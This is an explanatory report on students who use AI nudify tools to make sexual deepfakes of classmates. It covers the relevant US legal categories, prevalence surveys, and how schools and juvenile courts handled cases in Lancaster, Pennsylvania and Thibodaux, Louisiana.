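# How schools and juvenile courts handle students who make sexual deepfakes of classmates

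## What is a sexual deepfake of a classmate?

A sexual deepfake is a fake but realistic nude or sexual image or video of a real, identifiable person, made with artificial intelligence (AI). The person shown never posed for it and may not know it exists. Since 2023, students have made such images of schoolmates, usually from an ordinary photograph in which the schoolmate is clothed. The map behind Indicator's *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers* links to 88 school incidents in 28 countries.

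Students usually make these images with a nudify tool, which is an app, website or chatbot feature that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. Despite the name, the tool does not reveal the person's actual body. Pfefferkorn (2025) explains in *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a Stanford University policy brief, that developers train these tools on pornographic pictures. The tool generates a body from patterns in those pictures and fits it to the person in the photograph. Classmates recognise the face, and many cannot tell that the rest is invented.

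A student who creates such an image is its maker, even if it never leaves their phone, but a student who only forwards it is not. Researchers have several names for the images, including "deepfake nudes" and "synthetic nonconsensual explicit imagery". *We're utterly ill-prepared to deal with something like this* (Wei, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), an interview study with 17 American teachers, uses the second term and classes the images as a form of image-based sexual abuse. McGlynn and Rackley proposed that umbrella term in 2017 for making or sharing private sexual images without consent.

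### From face-swaps to a single photograph

Fake nudes are older than AI, but convincing ones used to take time and skill with photo-editing software. The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, when a Reddit user with that name posted fake sexual videos of celebrities. Early deepfake software swapped a famous face onto a body in existing footage. It needed many pictures of the face and a user with technical knowledge, so few people could make a good fake.

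*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) dates the big change to 2021 and 2022, when developers released open-source diffusion models. A diffusion model learns from an enormous collection of captioned pictures. It makes a new picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step until the result fits the user's instruction. Anyone can download an open-source model, alter it and switch off its filters, and the developers then cannot recall it.

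Making a sexual deepfake of a particular person used to require adapting a model with about 20 clear photographs of them, which were easy to find for celebrities. Commercial sellers then automated the process, and He and Billen (2025) point out in *Digital Exploitation* that a single fully clothed photograph became enough. Such a photograph exists of nearly every student. Some services charge as little as six US cents an image. Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that many services not only remove clothes but also place the person in a sexual scene or turn a still picture into a short video.

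### Who the targets are

If a fake needs only one photograph, the target no longer has to be famous. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested this on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where users post a picture of someone and ask others to make a sexual fake. The study collected 3,661 threads from 41 days in early 2026. Automated classifiers identified 24,105 sexual fakes, about a third of them videos. Just under 56 per cent showed someone who was not classed as a celebrity, a category that included online influencers with more than 10,000 followers. The share was about 75 per cent among the 16,876 requests, which are a more direct sign of whom users want to see.

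Cui and colleagues compare their 56 per cent with 4.7 per cent in earlier research and describe a shift from public figures to people in users' own social circles. Part of that gap probably comes from where the earlier researchers looked. One prominent marketplace in the older studies allowed only celebrity targets, and the 4chan board had no such rule. The classification is also imprecise. The celebrity classifier was right on 88 of 100 test images, and it was told to name a celebrity only when very confident, so it could easily have counted minor public figures as ordinary people. Still, the 2026 figure does not depend on the comparison, and an error of that size would not reduce three-quarters of requests to a minority.

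The study cannot show how many of these people were students or how many knew the person who made the request. Some of the users who took requests asked for the target's name and relationship to the requester, which suggests that some targets were acquaintances.

The evidence about schools comes from reported incidents. Students share these images of "mostly female" peers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In the cases at ten American middle and high schools that Wei and colleagues gathered from the press, boys made the images, and the classmates in them were girls, some as young as 12. However, in *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 by the American child-protection non-profit Thorn, both boys and girls reported that someone had made such an image of them.

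### How an incident unfolds

A sexual deepfake of a classmate starts with a photograph, which the maker may take in person or copy from the classmate's social media account, the school's website or a yearbook. Copying such a picture attracts no attention. Because an ordinary picture is enough, a student who has never sent anyone an intimate photograph is as vulnerable as one who has.

In a survey reported by Education Week (2025), 71 per cent of the young people who said they had made deepfakes of others had found the technology through social media, and 53 per cent through a search engine. Pfefferkorn's 52 interviewees, who came from schools, police forces, technology companies and elsewhere, mentioned students who thought it was funny, students who meant to bully, and sextortion, in which someone threatens to release an image unless the victim does as told. Thorn also lists sexual curiosity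 and pressure from friends as motives.

Next, the maker shows the image to other students on a phone, or sends it to a friend or a group chat. The first group to see it can be small, as in one alleged case at a high school in Pennsylvania. According to 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart*, a first-year student allegedly used a paid app to make sexual images of five girls in his school. He discussed it with friends on Snapchat, where he wrote that he had spent $250. The next morning he stayed at home, while the girls and his friends went to school. One of the girls texted her mother that the boys were defending him and denying that they had seen anything, which she said was untrue.

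By this point a rumour is usually going around, and the girl in the picture may be among the last to hear it. She may learn of the image from a friend without having seen it or knowing who has a copy. Adults can find out even later. Scientific American's *Teens Are Spreading Deepfake Nudes of One Another. It's No Joke* describes a New Jersey high school where more than 30 girls had reportedly appeared in such images by the time staff learned of them.

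Many incidents are never reported to an adult. In Thorn's survey, 62 per cent of young people who had never been targets said they would tell a parent or another trusted adult. Of those who had been targets, 34 per cent had told a parent or trusted relative, 23 per cent had reported the person to their school, and 48 per cent had blocked the person online. Only 82 respondents had been targets, so their percentages could each be off by about ten points, but that is not enough to explain the gap between 62 and 34 per cent. A school that has received no reports may therefore still have had incidents.

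### Making, possessing, showing, distributing

Students can make, possess, show or distribute the same image, and rules treat these acts differently. Possessing an image means keeping it on a phone or in an account, which can include receiving it in a chat and never deleting it. Showing it means letting someone look without giving them a copy. Distributing it means messaging or posting a copy.

Laws against sexual images of children cover the widest range of these acts. Wei and colleagues report that the FBI considers it illegal to create, possess or distribute such images, even synthetic ones. On that view, someone who makes an image commits an offence even if they never show it to anyone. Most young people seem to know this. Of Thorn's respondents, 80 per cent thought it illegal for a minor to make a deepfake nude of another minor, while 19 per cent thought it legal.

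Laws against "revenge porn", which 49 American states had passed by the time of Wei and colleagues' study, are narrower. They target the distribution of intimate images without consent, so they may not cover someone who makes an image but keeps it private, and some don't cover fakes. Showing someone the image on a phone is hard to prove because it leaves no message and creates no new copy, and whether it counts as distribution depends on how the statute defines the word.

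A school's disciplinary code need not define misconduct the way criminal law does. A Texas bill that Pfefferkorn describes, which did not pass, would have required school districts to cover both the production and the distribution of deepfake nudes in their cyberbullying policies. Its provision on disciplining students, however, concerned releasing the images or threatening to release them.

### CSAM, NCII and morphed images

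A sexual deepfake of a classmate can fall into more than one legal category. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the current term for sexual images of people under 18, though many statutes still use the older term "child pornography". A minor's agreement does not make such an image lawful. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images, real or fake, of a person of any age that someone shares without that person's consent.

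A morphed image is an image of a real child that someone has altered to look nude or sexual. U.S. federal law treats it as child pornography. The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, section 2256 of title 18, covers images made using a real minor, computer-generated images that an ordinary viewer could not distinguish from those, and any image "created, adapted, or modified" so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. This last provision fits deepfakes of classmates. "Identifiable" means that people could recognise the minor from the face or another distinguishing feature, and prosecutors do not have to prove who the minor is.

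All of these definitions depend on "sexually explicit conduct". The federal list of such conduct includes the "lascivious exhibition" of certain parts of the body, but not nudity as such. A fake nude of a 15-year-old is therefore not automatically child pornography under federal law, though most people would call it that.

Suppose a student in the last year of high school uses the same tool to make sexual deepfakes of two classmates, one aged 17 and one aged 18, and sends both images to a group chat. Both images are NCII, and the image of the 17-year-old also looks like CSAM. The image of the 18-year-old can qualify as CSAM too if the student made it from a photograph in last year's yearbook, because the federal definition of an identifiable minor includes a person "whose image as a minor was used" to make the picture.

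States disagree on which legal category sexual deepfakes belong in. By August 2024, according to Wei and colleagues, 29 states had passed measures that explicitly addressed the creation of synthetic sexual images. Eighteen of them had widened their child pornography laws to include digitally generated content, while others had amended their revenge porn laws instead. The same deepfake could therefore count as child pornography in one state and revenge porn in another.

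### Juvenile court

In the United States, a police case against a student under 18 normally goes to a juvenile court, which handles offences by minors. Rehabilitation is a stated aim of these courts, so the judge considers the student's home, schooling and prospects as well as guilt. The public often cannot attend, and in most states a judge decides the case without a jury.

Juvenile courts also use different terms from adult courts. Adjudication is the court's finding that a minor committed an offence, the counterpart of a conviction. Disposition is the order that follows, such as probation or required counselling, and is the counterpart of a sentence. Diversion handles a case outside formal prosecution, perhaps through a course, and a minor who completes it usually avoids an adjudication. Expungement erases or seals the record after a set time. Details vary by state, and states can move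 some older teenagers accused of serious offences into adult court.

Pfefferkorn found in 2025 that criminal charges against minors over deepfake nudes appeared to be rare in the United States, and that recent state laws on AI-made CSAM mostly did not address children as offenders. A few of those laws require counselling or an educational programme for young or first-time offenders.

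## How often does it happen in schools?

Journalists and campaigners have counted the cases that became public, while researchers have surveyed young people or school principals. The surveys give much higher numbers. A 2026 map of news reports lists several hundred targets worldwide, whereas the largest survey estimate is 1.2 million children in 11 countries in a single year.

### Cases in the news

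The map comes from Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, and the magazine WIRED. Each entry links to coverage of an incident at or around a school in which someone used an AI tool to "undress" girls or young women. The 88 entries cover more than 640 children. Indicator chose school cases because they are easier to compare, so the map leaves out deepfakes of university students and teachers, and of minors whose cases had no link to a school.

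The figure of 640 is too low even for those 88 incidents, because many of the articles don't give the number of students in the images. It also depends heavily on a few large cases. He and Billen mention an American incident that targeted as many as 46 girls, about six times the average for incidents on the map.

Most incidents probably never reach the news. Most of the targets in Thorn's 2024 survey did not tell their school, and only 21 per cent went to the police. He and Billen write that many victims keep quiet because they fear retaliation or further exposure. For that reason Encode, the advocacy group where both work, added an anonymous reporting form to its map of American cases. Even cases that reach the police may stay out of the news, because juvenile courts often hold hearings in private.

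Coverage also varies between countries. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. They list uneven geographic coverage and selective reporting among the known weaknesses of this method. A country with few recorded incidents may have had few incidents or may have few reporters covering them.

It is hard to tell from news reports whether the problem is growing. Wei and colleagues found cases at ten American schools, and a later map lists 88 incidents, but it covers 28 countries. Reporters and parents may also be reporting more cases because they now know what a nudify app is, which most of them did not in 2023.

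### What the surveys found

UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, worked with the international police organisation INTERPOL and with ECPAT International, a network that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children. The main results are in *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026). Thorn has asked young Americans the same question twice, most recently in *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). For *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families about media, asked teenagers about both making and seeing AI sexual content. *Students are using AI to mock and humiliate teachers* (2026) reports the results of a survey of school principals by RAND, an American research organisation.

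| Survey | Who answered, and when | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNICEF | About 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries; published February 2026 | Sexually explicit deepfakes made from the child's own images in the past year | Up to 1 in 25 in some countries; 1.2 million children in all |
| Thorn, first survey | 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20; September and October 2024 | "has anyone ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of you?" | 6% (1 in 17) yes; 13% (1 in 8) knew someone targeted while under 18 |
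| Thorn, second survey | 657 Americans aged 13 to 17; November and December 2025 | The same question | 4% yes |
| Common Sense Media | 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17; autumn 2025 | "Have you or someone you know ever created AI-generated nudes or sexual content?" | 8% had; 13% knew someone who had |
| RAND | American school principals, about the 2023 and 2024 school years | Bullying that involved AI-generated deepfakes | 13% of principals; 22% in high schools, 20% in middle schools |

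The figure of 1.2 million children is an estimate that UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos scaled up from a survey of about 11,000. For each country, the researchers combined the share of children who reported a deepfake with UN population figures and an estimate of how many children use the internet. In a country with five million internet users aged 12 to 17, if 20 of 1,000 children surveyed said yes, the estimate would be 100,000 children, and ten more yeses would add 50,000. The samples were nationally representative, so the total is probably of the right order of magnitude. But it covers deepfakes made by anyone, including adults and strangers online, and it can't be broken down to show how many were made by classmates.

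Thorn's figures have the same limitation, because its question doesn't mention school. They also cover a child's whole life, so a 17-year-old who says yes may mean something that happened at 13, and the 6 per cent is not comparable with UNICEF's yearly rates. The fall from 6 to 4 per cent between the two surveys is not good evidence of a decline, because with samples of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of slightly more than two points. The second survey also used volunteers from commercial survey panels, whose parents had to agree, and Thorn warns that children in very restrictive homes may be less likely to take part.

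The press reports describe mostly girls as targets, but in Thorn's 2025 survey 5 per cent of boys and 2 per cent of girls said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them. In 2024 the highest rate among minors was 10 per cent, for boys aged 13 and 14. That group had only 146 boys, so the figure represents about 15 of them. Newspapers may miss fakes that boys make of their male friends as a joke, or that blackmailers make of boys. Some young boys may also not have taken the question seriously. Thorn says the result needs further investigation.

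Common Sense Media's 8 per cent is the highest figure for making, and its question was by far the broadest. The survey's "AI-generated sexual content" includes pictures of cartoon characters, celebrities, invented people and the respondent, as well as pictures of people in merely suggestive clothing. Common Sense Media asked the 231 teenagers who had made such content, or knew someone who had, what it showed. Of these, 63 per cent said it showed themselves or people they knew, and 36 per cent chose the narrower answer, "peers or friends, or other people I know". This second group makes up about 6 per cent of all the teenagers surveyed, and it includes those who only knew a maker. The share who had personally made a sexual image of a schoolmate must therefore be well below 8 per cent.

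The same survey provides a rough check on Thorn's figures. Among teenagers who had seen AI sexual content, 11 per cent had seen some that depicted them, which is about 5 per cent of the whole sample. That is close to Thorn's 4 and 6 per cent, although some of these teenagers had made the images themselves.

Common Sense Media reported that boys were "almost three times as likely" as girls to have made AI sexual content, 11 per cent against 4. Thorn's second survey found the opposite, with 3 per cent of girls and 1 per cent of boys saying they had made a deepfake nude of someone else, but that result rests on about 13 people and is weak evidence. Common Sense Media's result rests on roughly a hundred people and fits the documented school cases, in which boys made the images. But it covers every kind of AI sexual content, so the ratio for deepfakes of classmates could be quite different.

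RAND's figure comes from principals and counts each school once, however many incidents it had. Principals can report only the incidents they heard about, which lowers the figure, but "deepfakes" includes fake videos with nothing sexual in them, which can raise it considerably. In a Center for Democracy and Technology (2024) survey, 40 per cent of students knew of a deepfake of someone connected with their school, but only 15 per cent had heard of a sexual one.

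Even so, the principals' answers show that the map misses many incidents. The United States has about 100,000 public schools, so 13 per cent would be around 13,000. If only one in ten of those had dealt with a sexual deepfake, that would still be 1,300 schools in one country, while the map lists 88 incidents worldwide.

### Knowing someone who did it

Surveys often ask students whether they know someone who has made a sexual deepfake or been the target of one, because people answer more freely about others than about themselves. The resulting percentages are easy to misread as the share of students involved.

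Suppose that 1 student in 1,000 is a maker and that each student knows 150 peers. The chance that any one of those peers is not a maker is 0.999. The chance that none of the 150 is a maker is 0.999 multiplied by itself 150 times:

1 − 0.999^150 ≈ 0.14

So about 14 per cent of students know someone who has made a sexual deepfake of a classmate, even though only 0.1 per cent have made one. At that rate, the chance that a high school of 1,000 students has at least one maker is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. A country could therefore have makers in most of its high schools even if only one student in 1,000 had ever made an image.

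The calculation assumes that makers are spread evenly and that everyone who knows a maker is aware of what they did. Neither is likely. If makers cluster in certain schools or groups of friends, fewer students will know one. Many makers also presumably keep quiet about what they did.

In Thorn's first survey, 2 per cent of respondents (24 people) said they had made a deepfake nude of someone else. Most of them had made images of adults, but 36 per cent had made one of a minor, or about 0.7 per cent of all respondents. If every young person had 150 acquaintances and nobody kept the images secret, about 65 per cent would know someone who had made a deepfake nude of a minor. In the survey, 7 per cent said they did.

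The gap for targets is similar. If 6 per cent of young people have been targets, then someone with only 20 friends should have a 71 per cent chance of knowing one, and 13 per cent of Thorn's respondents did. (The match isn't exact, since the 6 per cent includes people targeted as adults.)

Part of the explanation must be that targets stay silent, since only 23 per cent had told friends they knew offline. Clustering will account for some of it too. But the self-reports may also be too high. When a behaviour is this rare, a few careless or joking answers distort the result badly. If 12 of the 24 people who said they had made a deepfake answered falsely, the real rate would be half the reported one. Thorn sees the opposite risk, that people hide what they have done or never learn that someone made an image of them. Both errors probably occur, and the published figures don't show which is larger.

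The estimates vary fairly widely. About one American teenager in 20 says that someone has made a sexual deepfake of them, and a classmate was responsible in a smaller, unknown number of cases. Reports from schools suggest a lower rate. If high schools had 1,000 students each, 22 per cent of them had one student who made deepfakes, and principals heard of every case, about 1 student in 4,000 would have made one. Principals do not hear of every case, so that figure is too low, although their survey also counted non-sexual deepfakes.

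### The tipline figures

News stories about school deepfakes often quote a much steeper rise. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, runs a tipline to which online companies must report apparent CSAM that they find on their services. *Rise of deepfake cyberbullying poses a growing problem for schools*, an Associated Press story that PBS and Education Week carried, gives totals of 4,700 AI-related reports for 2023 and 440,000 for the first half of 2025, more than 90 times as many in half the time.

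A large part of this increase may have nothing to do with new fakes. Companies that build image-generating models collect enormous numbers of pictures from the internet. Before training, some screen these pictures for CSAM by hash matching, which recognises copies of known images by their digital fingerprints. If each match leads to a report, and the report counts as AI-related because it concerns an AI company's training data, a few companies could add hundreds of thousands of reports when they start screening. The pictures might be decades-old photographs of real abuse. It is unclear how much of the rise comes from screening, and the two totals do not separate these reports from reports of AI-made images.

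The tipline is also poorly suited to finding the images that students make. A new fake has no fingerprint on file, so hash matching will not recognise it. If the fake stays on a phone or in a private chat between friends, companies may never see it, and NCMEC will learn of it only if someone reports it.

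## How did one case run from the first report to the courts?

In November 2023, someone sent an anonymous tip about fake nude images at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania. The two makers admitted felonies in juvenile court in March 2026, and a lawsuit against the school is still open. The juvenile court let the public in, so the case has left a much fuller record than most. (The alleged case involving a paid app and five girls happened at a different Pennsylvania school.)

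### The tip and the denial

Two boys, both 14 at the time, were making sexual deepfakes of girls they knew and trading them in a private chat on Discord, a messaging platform. In November 2023 one of them sent an image to a different chat room, apparently by mistake, according to the statement the Lancaster County District Attorney's Office issued when it charged them. The other members of that room were students at the school, and one of them deleted the picture and removed the boy from the room.

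The tip came through Safe2Say Something, an anonymous service that the state Attorney General's Office runs for reports of threats to school safety. The tip named a student and relayed a rumour that he had AI-altered nude images of other students and had sent them through Discord or another texting app. After receiving the tip, the school asked the student about the allegation. The head of school later told police that the student had denied it. Scolforo (2024) reported this account for the Associated Press in *A teen boy has been removed from school*, citing a police affidavit.

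The families and the school disagree about what else the school did. The families allege in their later lawsuit that staff interviewed no other students, looked at no devices and told no parents. The school says it investigated and sent its findings to the Attorney General's Office in December 2023. The school did not contact local police or ChildLine, the state's child-abuse hotline, at that stage.

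The boys kept making images until May 2024. Prosecutors have not said how many the boys made after the tip, so nobody outside the investigation can tell how much an earlier call to the police would have prevented. The denial was weak evidence because at least one other student had seen an image in the wrong chat room and could have contradicted it.

### The parents go to the police

In May 2024 the school received more information about the same allegations. One mother picked up her daughter from school that spring and found her crying because there were naked pictures of her at school. The mother told the principal that she would call the police if the school did not, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse* (2024). The families' lawsuit says a parent made the first police report on 29 May. The school reported to ChildLine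 on 4 June but did not separately notify the police.

Detectives obtained a search warrant for an iPhone linked to a 15-year-old and seized it in August, nine months after the tip. By November he was no longer at the school. The phone also held CSAM unrelated to the deepfakes. Most of the evidence about the deepfakes was 347 images and videos from Discord's records, a number later reports rounded to "about 350."

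As police worked through the files, the number of victims they had identified rose from 22 to 46 by early November 2024 and to 60 by December. All were female. Forty-eight were students at the school, and the other 12 were acquaintances who appeared in photographs the boys had used. Many of the girls had to identify their own faces in the images for detectives.

### The school's leaders leave

On 8 November 2024 most of the 225 students in the upper school walked out of class to protest against the administration's handling of the case. Three days later a lawyer for some of the families wrote to the board of trustees. Government Technology's *Parents to Sue Pennsylvania School District Over Deepfakes* reprints the letter, which gave the board 48 hours to meet eight requests. The families wanted the head of school and the board president to resign. They also wanted staff training on reporting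 abuse, a full-time safety officer, free outside counselling for victims and a forensics firm to find out where the images had gone.

The deadline passed, and on 14 November parents sued the school, the head and the board president. The parents represented 46 victims, according to WHP 580's *Lancaster School Faces Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Explicit Photos of Student* (2024). The next day the school announced that it had "parted ways" with the head, and the board president stepped down. By then a year had passed since the tip. By early December the school had trauma specialists on campus every day, offering students free support.

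### The charges

The District Attorney's Office announced charges against both boys on 5 December 2024. Newspapers reported 59 counts each of sexual abuse of children and of possessing child pornography, but one boy faced 240 counts in total and the other faced 241, with the extra count for the unrelated material on his phone. Prosecutors charged four of the offences once for each of the 59 victims under 18, however many pictures showed her. The sixtieth victim was over 18, so the counts for sexual abuse of children did not cover her.

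The office decided not to charge anyone at the school, because the state's definition of child abuse, which determines what staff must report, excluded most harm by other children. The state Senate passed a bill to change that in November 2025, and the bill was before the House in March 2026.

The main charge, sexual abuse of children, comes under section 6312 of title 18 of Pennsylvania's statutes, the state's main law against making, sharing and keeping CSAM. In 2024 the legislature amended the criminal code to cover AI-generated images explicitly, but the change took effect on 20 December, 15 days after the charges and about seven months after the boys had stopped. The charges had to rest on the older wording because the U.S. Constitution bars states from punishing people under a law that did not exist when they acted.

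That wording applies to anyone who knowingly photographs, films or depicts on a computer a child under 18 in a prohibited sexual act or a simulation of one. Prohibited acts include nudity if the picture shows it for the sexual stimulation of a viewer. This is broader than the federal list, which does not include nudity as such. It also makes the boys' motive part of the offence, so their messages were important evidence. In them, the boys discussed altering the images for both of them to "enjoy", according to the District Attorney's Office.

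It is less clear that a morphed image depicts a child in such an act, since the girl was clothed in the original photograph and the body is not hers. The Attorney General's Office, which took over the prosecution, treated the images as CSAM. The parents' lawyer had argued in the 2024 letter that state and federal law had long prohibited such images, citing the federal provision on pictures altered to show an identifiable minor. A defence lawyer could reply that Pennsylvania's older law has no such provision, and that none of the girls had performed or simulated a sexual act.

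No judge had to choose between these readings, because the boys admitted the offence. Heidi Freese, who represented one of them, said afterwards that "very interesting, underlying legal issues" would have to wait for a different case. She did not name them, but the choice between these readings is an obvious candidate. Pennsylvania prosecutors no longer need the older reading for images made after 20 December 2024, so it matters mainly for earlier ones.

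### The admissions and the open hearing

On 12 March 2026 both boys, by then 16, admitted 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teenagers Admit in Juvenile Court to Numerous Felonies* (2026) specifies that these were for manufacturing CSAM. They also admitted conspiracy and a misdemeanour involving obscene material, for a total of 61 counts, about a quarter of the original list. None of the felonies was for possessing or sharing the images. The case shows that making such images can lead to dozens of felony counts even when almost all of them stay between two people.

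Judge Leonard G. Brown III adjudicated both boys delinquent. The admission covered 59 girls, and there were about 350 images. Some reports, including WHYY's *Pa. teens get probation after using AI to create fake nudes* (2026), mistakenly describe the admission as covering 59 images.

The disposition hearing followed on 25 March. It was open to the public because the charges would be felonies in an adult court, and more than 100 students and parents from the school came. Scolforo (2026), in *Two private school boys get probation for using AI*, reported that victims told the judge about anxiety attacks, trouble concentrating on schoolwork and a fear that the images would surface again. One said all of her friends had changed schools. Another accused one of the boys of "fake empathy", because girls had confided in him about the images before they knew he had helped to make them.

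Many of the victims asked for the toughest sentence, according to 2 News' *AI Abuse Images Pennsylvania School* (2026). Brown said the boys would probably be on their way to state prison if they had been adults. He also said he had not heard either of them apologise or take responsibility, and that they should use the opportunity to examine themselves. Both had declined several invitations to speak. They may have felt no remorse, but they may also have been following legal advice, since a lawyer for at least ten of the victims had said the day before that he expected to file a civil claim.

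The judge's order was the same for each boy:

- six months of juvenile probation, in the custody of his parents
- 60 hours of community service
- no contact with the victims
- restitution to pay for victims' counselling

If a boy has no further legal trouble, the court can expunge his case after two years. The Attorney General's Office explained the order by citing the juvenile system's emphasis on rehabilitation. Victims who fear that the images will reappear have no comparable date when the matter ends.

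### $12,000 each, or $12,000 in all?

Reports of the restitution differ. Scolforo wrote that the amount was unspecified, but the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's press release, *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation*, gives it as $12,000. The headline could mean a single shared sum, but the text is clearer, stating that the teenagers "will each" serve probation, perform 60 hours of service and pay $12,000.

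The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lancaster County teens who created AI nude images of classmates* interpreted that sentence as $12,000 from each boy, and the Lewistown Sentinel's *Lancaster teens ordered to pay restitution in morphed image case* (2026) states that the judge ordered each juvenile to pay it. Both stories draw on the press release, so they add little independent proof. Scolforo, who reported from the hearing, provides better evidence by confirming that the 60 hours of community service were for each boy. "Each" in the press release therefore applies to more than the probation, and the restitution was almost certainly $12,000 each, or $24,000 in total.

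Split equally among 59 girls, $24,000 is about $407 each, which would pay for a few therapy sessions. Some of the girls had been living with the images for nearly two years.

### The federal lawsuit

On 15 June 2026 a group of the girls and their parents sued in federal court in Pennsylvania. The original defendants included the school and several AI companies that the plaintiffs could not yet name, according to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*. Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026) summarises the second amended complaint, which the plaintiffs filed on 23 November. The plaintiffs are 13 students and 18 parents, and the defendants now include the two boys and their parents. No court has ruled on whether the allegations that follow are true.

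The plaintiffs allege that the school was negligent and that it broke Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education, by responding to sexual harassment with "deliberate indifference". Title IX covers only schools that receive federal money, and a private school might not receive any. To argue that the law applies, the plaintiffs cite a federal programme that subsidises schools' internet access and a pandemic loan scheme for employers.

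Beyond inaction, the complaint alleges that the school discouraged students from talking to the police and withheld information from them, including the yearbook. It also alleges that when parents asked why the school had not acted, an assistant head replied that "boys will be boys". If the plaintiffs can prove these claims, the school will find it harder to argue that it simply misjudged an uncertain rumour.

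The plaintiffs are suing the AI companies for negligence and under a federal statute that lets victims of certain child-exploitation crimes seek damages. They allege that the platforms failed to check users' ages, moderate content or report CSAM. They seek at least $150,000 from each defendant that broke the relevant federal laws. But they do not know which tool the boys used or who ran it, and hope to find out through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. The police had a phone and the Discord records in 2024, but prosecutors did not name the tool in any public statement.

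The school asked the court in July to dismiss the suit. According to WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026), the school argued that the tip had already reached law enforcement because the Attorney General's Office runs Safe2Say. The school said the office could have investigated or called the local police but chose not to.

In November 2024 a spokesperson for the office said that its staff send tips on to "the respective law enforcement or school personnel", and had done so in this case. This confirms that state officials handled the tip, but not that any police force saw it. The District Attorney's Office said in 2024 that the school had not notified law enforcement after the tip. Both statements can be true. The office may have sent the tip to the school and expected it to act, and if the school expected the same of the office, nobody was investigating.

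The school filed its motion to dismiss against an earlier version of the complaint. An amended complaint normally replaces the one before it, so the school will probably have to renew its motion or respond to the new claims. By early December 2026, no ruling had been reported on whether the case can go ahead, and neither the boys, their parents nor any AI company had replied publicly.

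## What do American schools do when a student reports a deepfake?

American schools have no common procedure for handling these reports. A school in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, questioned the accused student, who denied the accusation, and did not call the police. A school district in California expelled five students within weeks. In Louisiana, a school district expelled one of the girls shown in deepfakes after she hit a boy who was sharing them. Surveys suggest that most teachers have never received a policy on sexual deepfakes, and that schools are quicker to punish the students they catch than to help the students in the images.

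### A report without a picture

At about 7 a.m. on 26 August 2025, three girls went to the guidance counsellor at Sixth Ward Middle School in Thibodaux, Louisiana. They had heard that boys were passing around AI-made nude images of girls at the school. One of the three, a 13-year-old eighth grader, had come to support her friends and did not yet know there were images of her too. Hollingsworth and Brook (2025) reconstructed the day for the Associated Press in *13-year-old girl attacked a boy*, partly from a recording of the girl's later disciplinary hearing.

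None of the girls had seen an image. Boys had told them about the images, and on that basis they accused a classmate and two students from other schools of making and spreading them on Snapchat and possibly TikTok. Snapchat deletes messages soon after the recipient views them. The sheriff's deputy assigned to the school searched social media and found nothing, and no student admitted to anything.

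The 13-year-old's father spoke to the counsellor that morning and came away believing the story was "just hearsay and rumors". During the day more girls reported that they were in the images. In the afternoon the 13-year-old went back to the counsellor and asked to call her father. She says the school refused. A lawyer for her family later told the school board that the answer was "We don't need to get parents involved right now", according to Louisiana Radio Network. She texted her sister that the problem was not "getting handled".

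The principal checked again at about 2 p.m. and still found no pictures. At the disciplinary hearing, the girl's lawyer asked why the deputy had not looked at the accused boy's phone and why the school had let the boy ride the same bus as the girl. The principal replied, "Kids lie a lot," and added that in 17 years they had done it all the time.

### The fight on the bus

About 15 minutes after that last check, the girl boarded the bus and saw the boy showing the images to a friend. She said she could see fake nudes of her friends on his phone, and a photograph taken on the bus supports her account. The superintendent later told the school board that the bus's video showed at least half a dozen students passing the images around.

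She slapped the boy, who shrugged it off, and then hit him again. According to the principal, she asked why she was the only one doing this, and two classmates joined in. She then climbed over a seat and punched and stomped on him. A student's video of the fight reached Facebook, where many people demanded that the school punish the attackers.

In a joint statement published by the Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office, *Lafourche Parish Officials Provide Additional Information Related to Sixth Ward Middle School*, the sheriff and the superintendent wrote that the school and the deputy began investigating immediately, interviewed several students and contacted parents during the day. They considered it correct to send students home as usual and continue the next morning because nobody had found an image and nothing pointed to violence.

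The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The father spoke to the counsellor in the morning, so the school may have contacted parents that day and still refused the girl a call in the afternoon. They mainly disagree about whether seven hours of questions and online searches were enough. An officer generally needs a warrant or the owner's consent to search a phone, and a judge might not have granted a warrant that day on second-hand reports. But the school did not need a warrant to keep the boy and the girl on separate buses, or to ask his parents to look at his phone.

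According to the joint statement, officers obtained search warrants for phones and social media accounts "in response to the video" of the fight. During that work, they finally found AI-generated nudes of eight girls at the school and two adults. The girls had been telling the truth, but the evidence was on students' devices and accounts, where a search of public social media could not have found it.

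### Who was punished

The girl had no disciplinary record. The district moved to expel her for 89 school days, a full semester, and sent her to an alternative school. A panel expelled her at a hearing on 15 September. The same day, detectives charged one of the boys with ten counts of unlawfully disseminating AI-created images, matching the number of people in the images, according to the Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office's *Sheriff Webre Provides Update on Sixth Ward Middle School Investigation* (2025). In December the sheriff's office brought identical charges against a second boy. It did not charge the girl, citing the "totality of the circumstances".

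Both boys face charges for sharing the images. The authorities' statements do not identify who made them.

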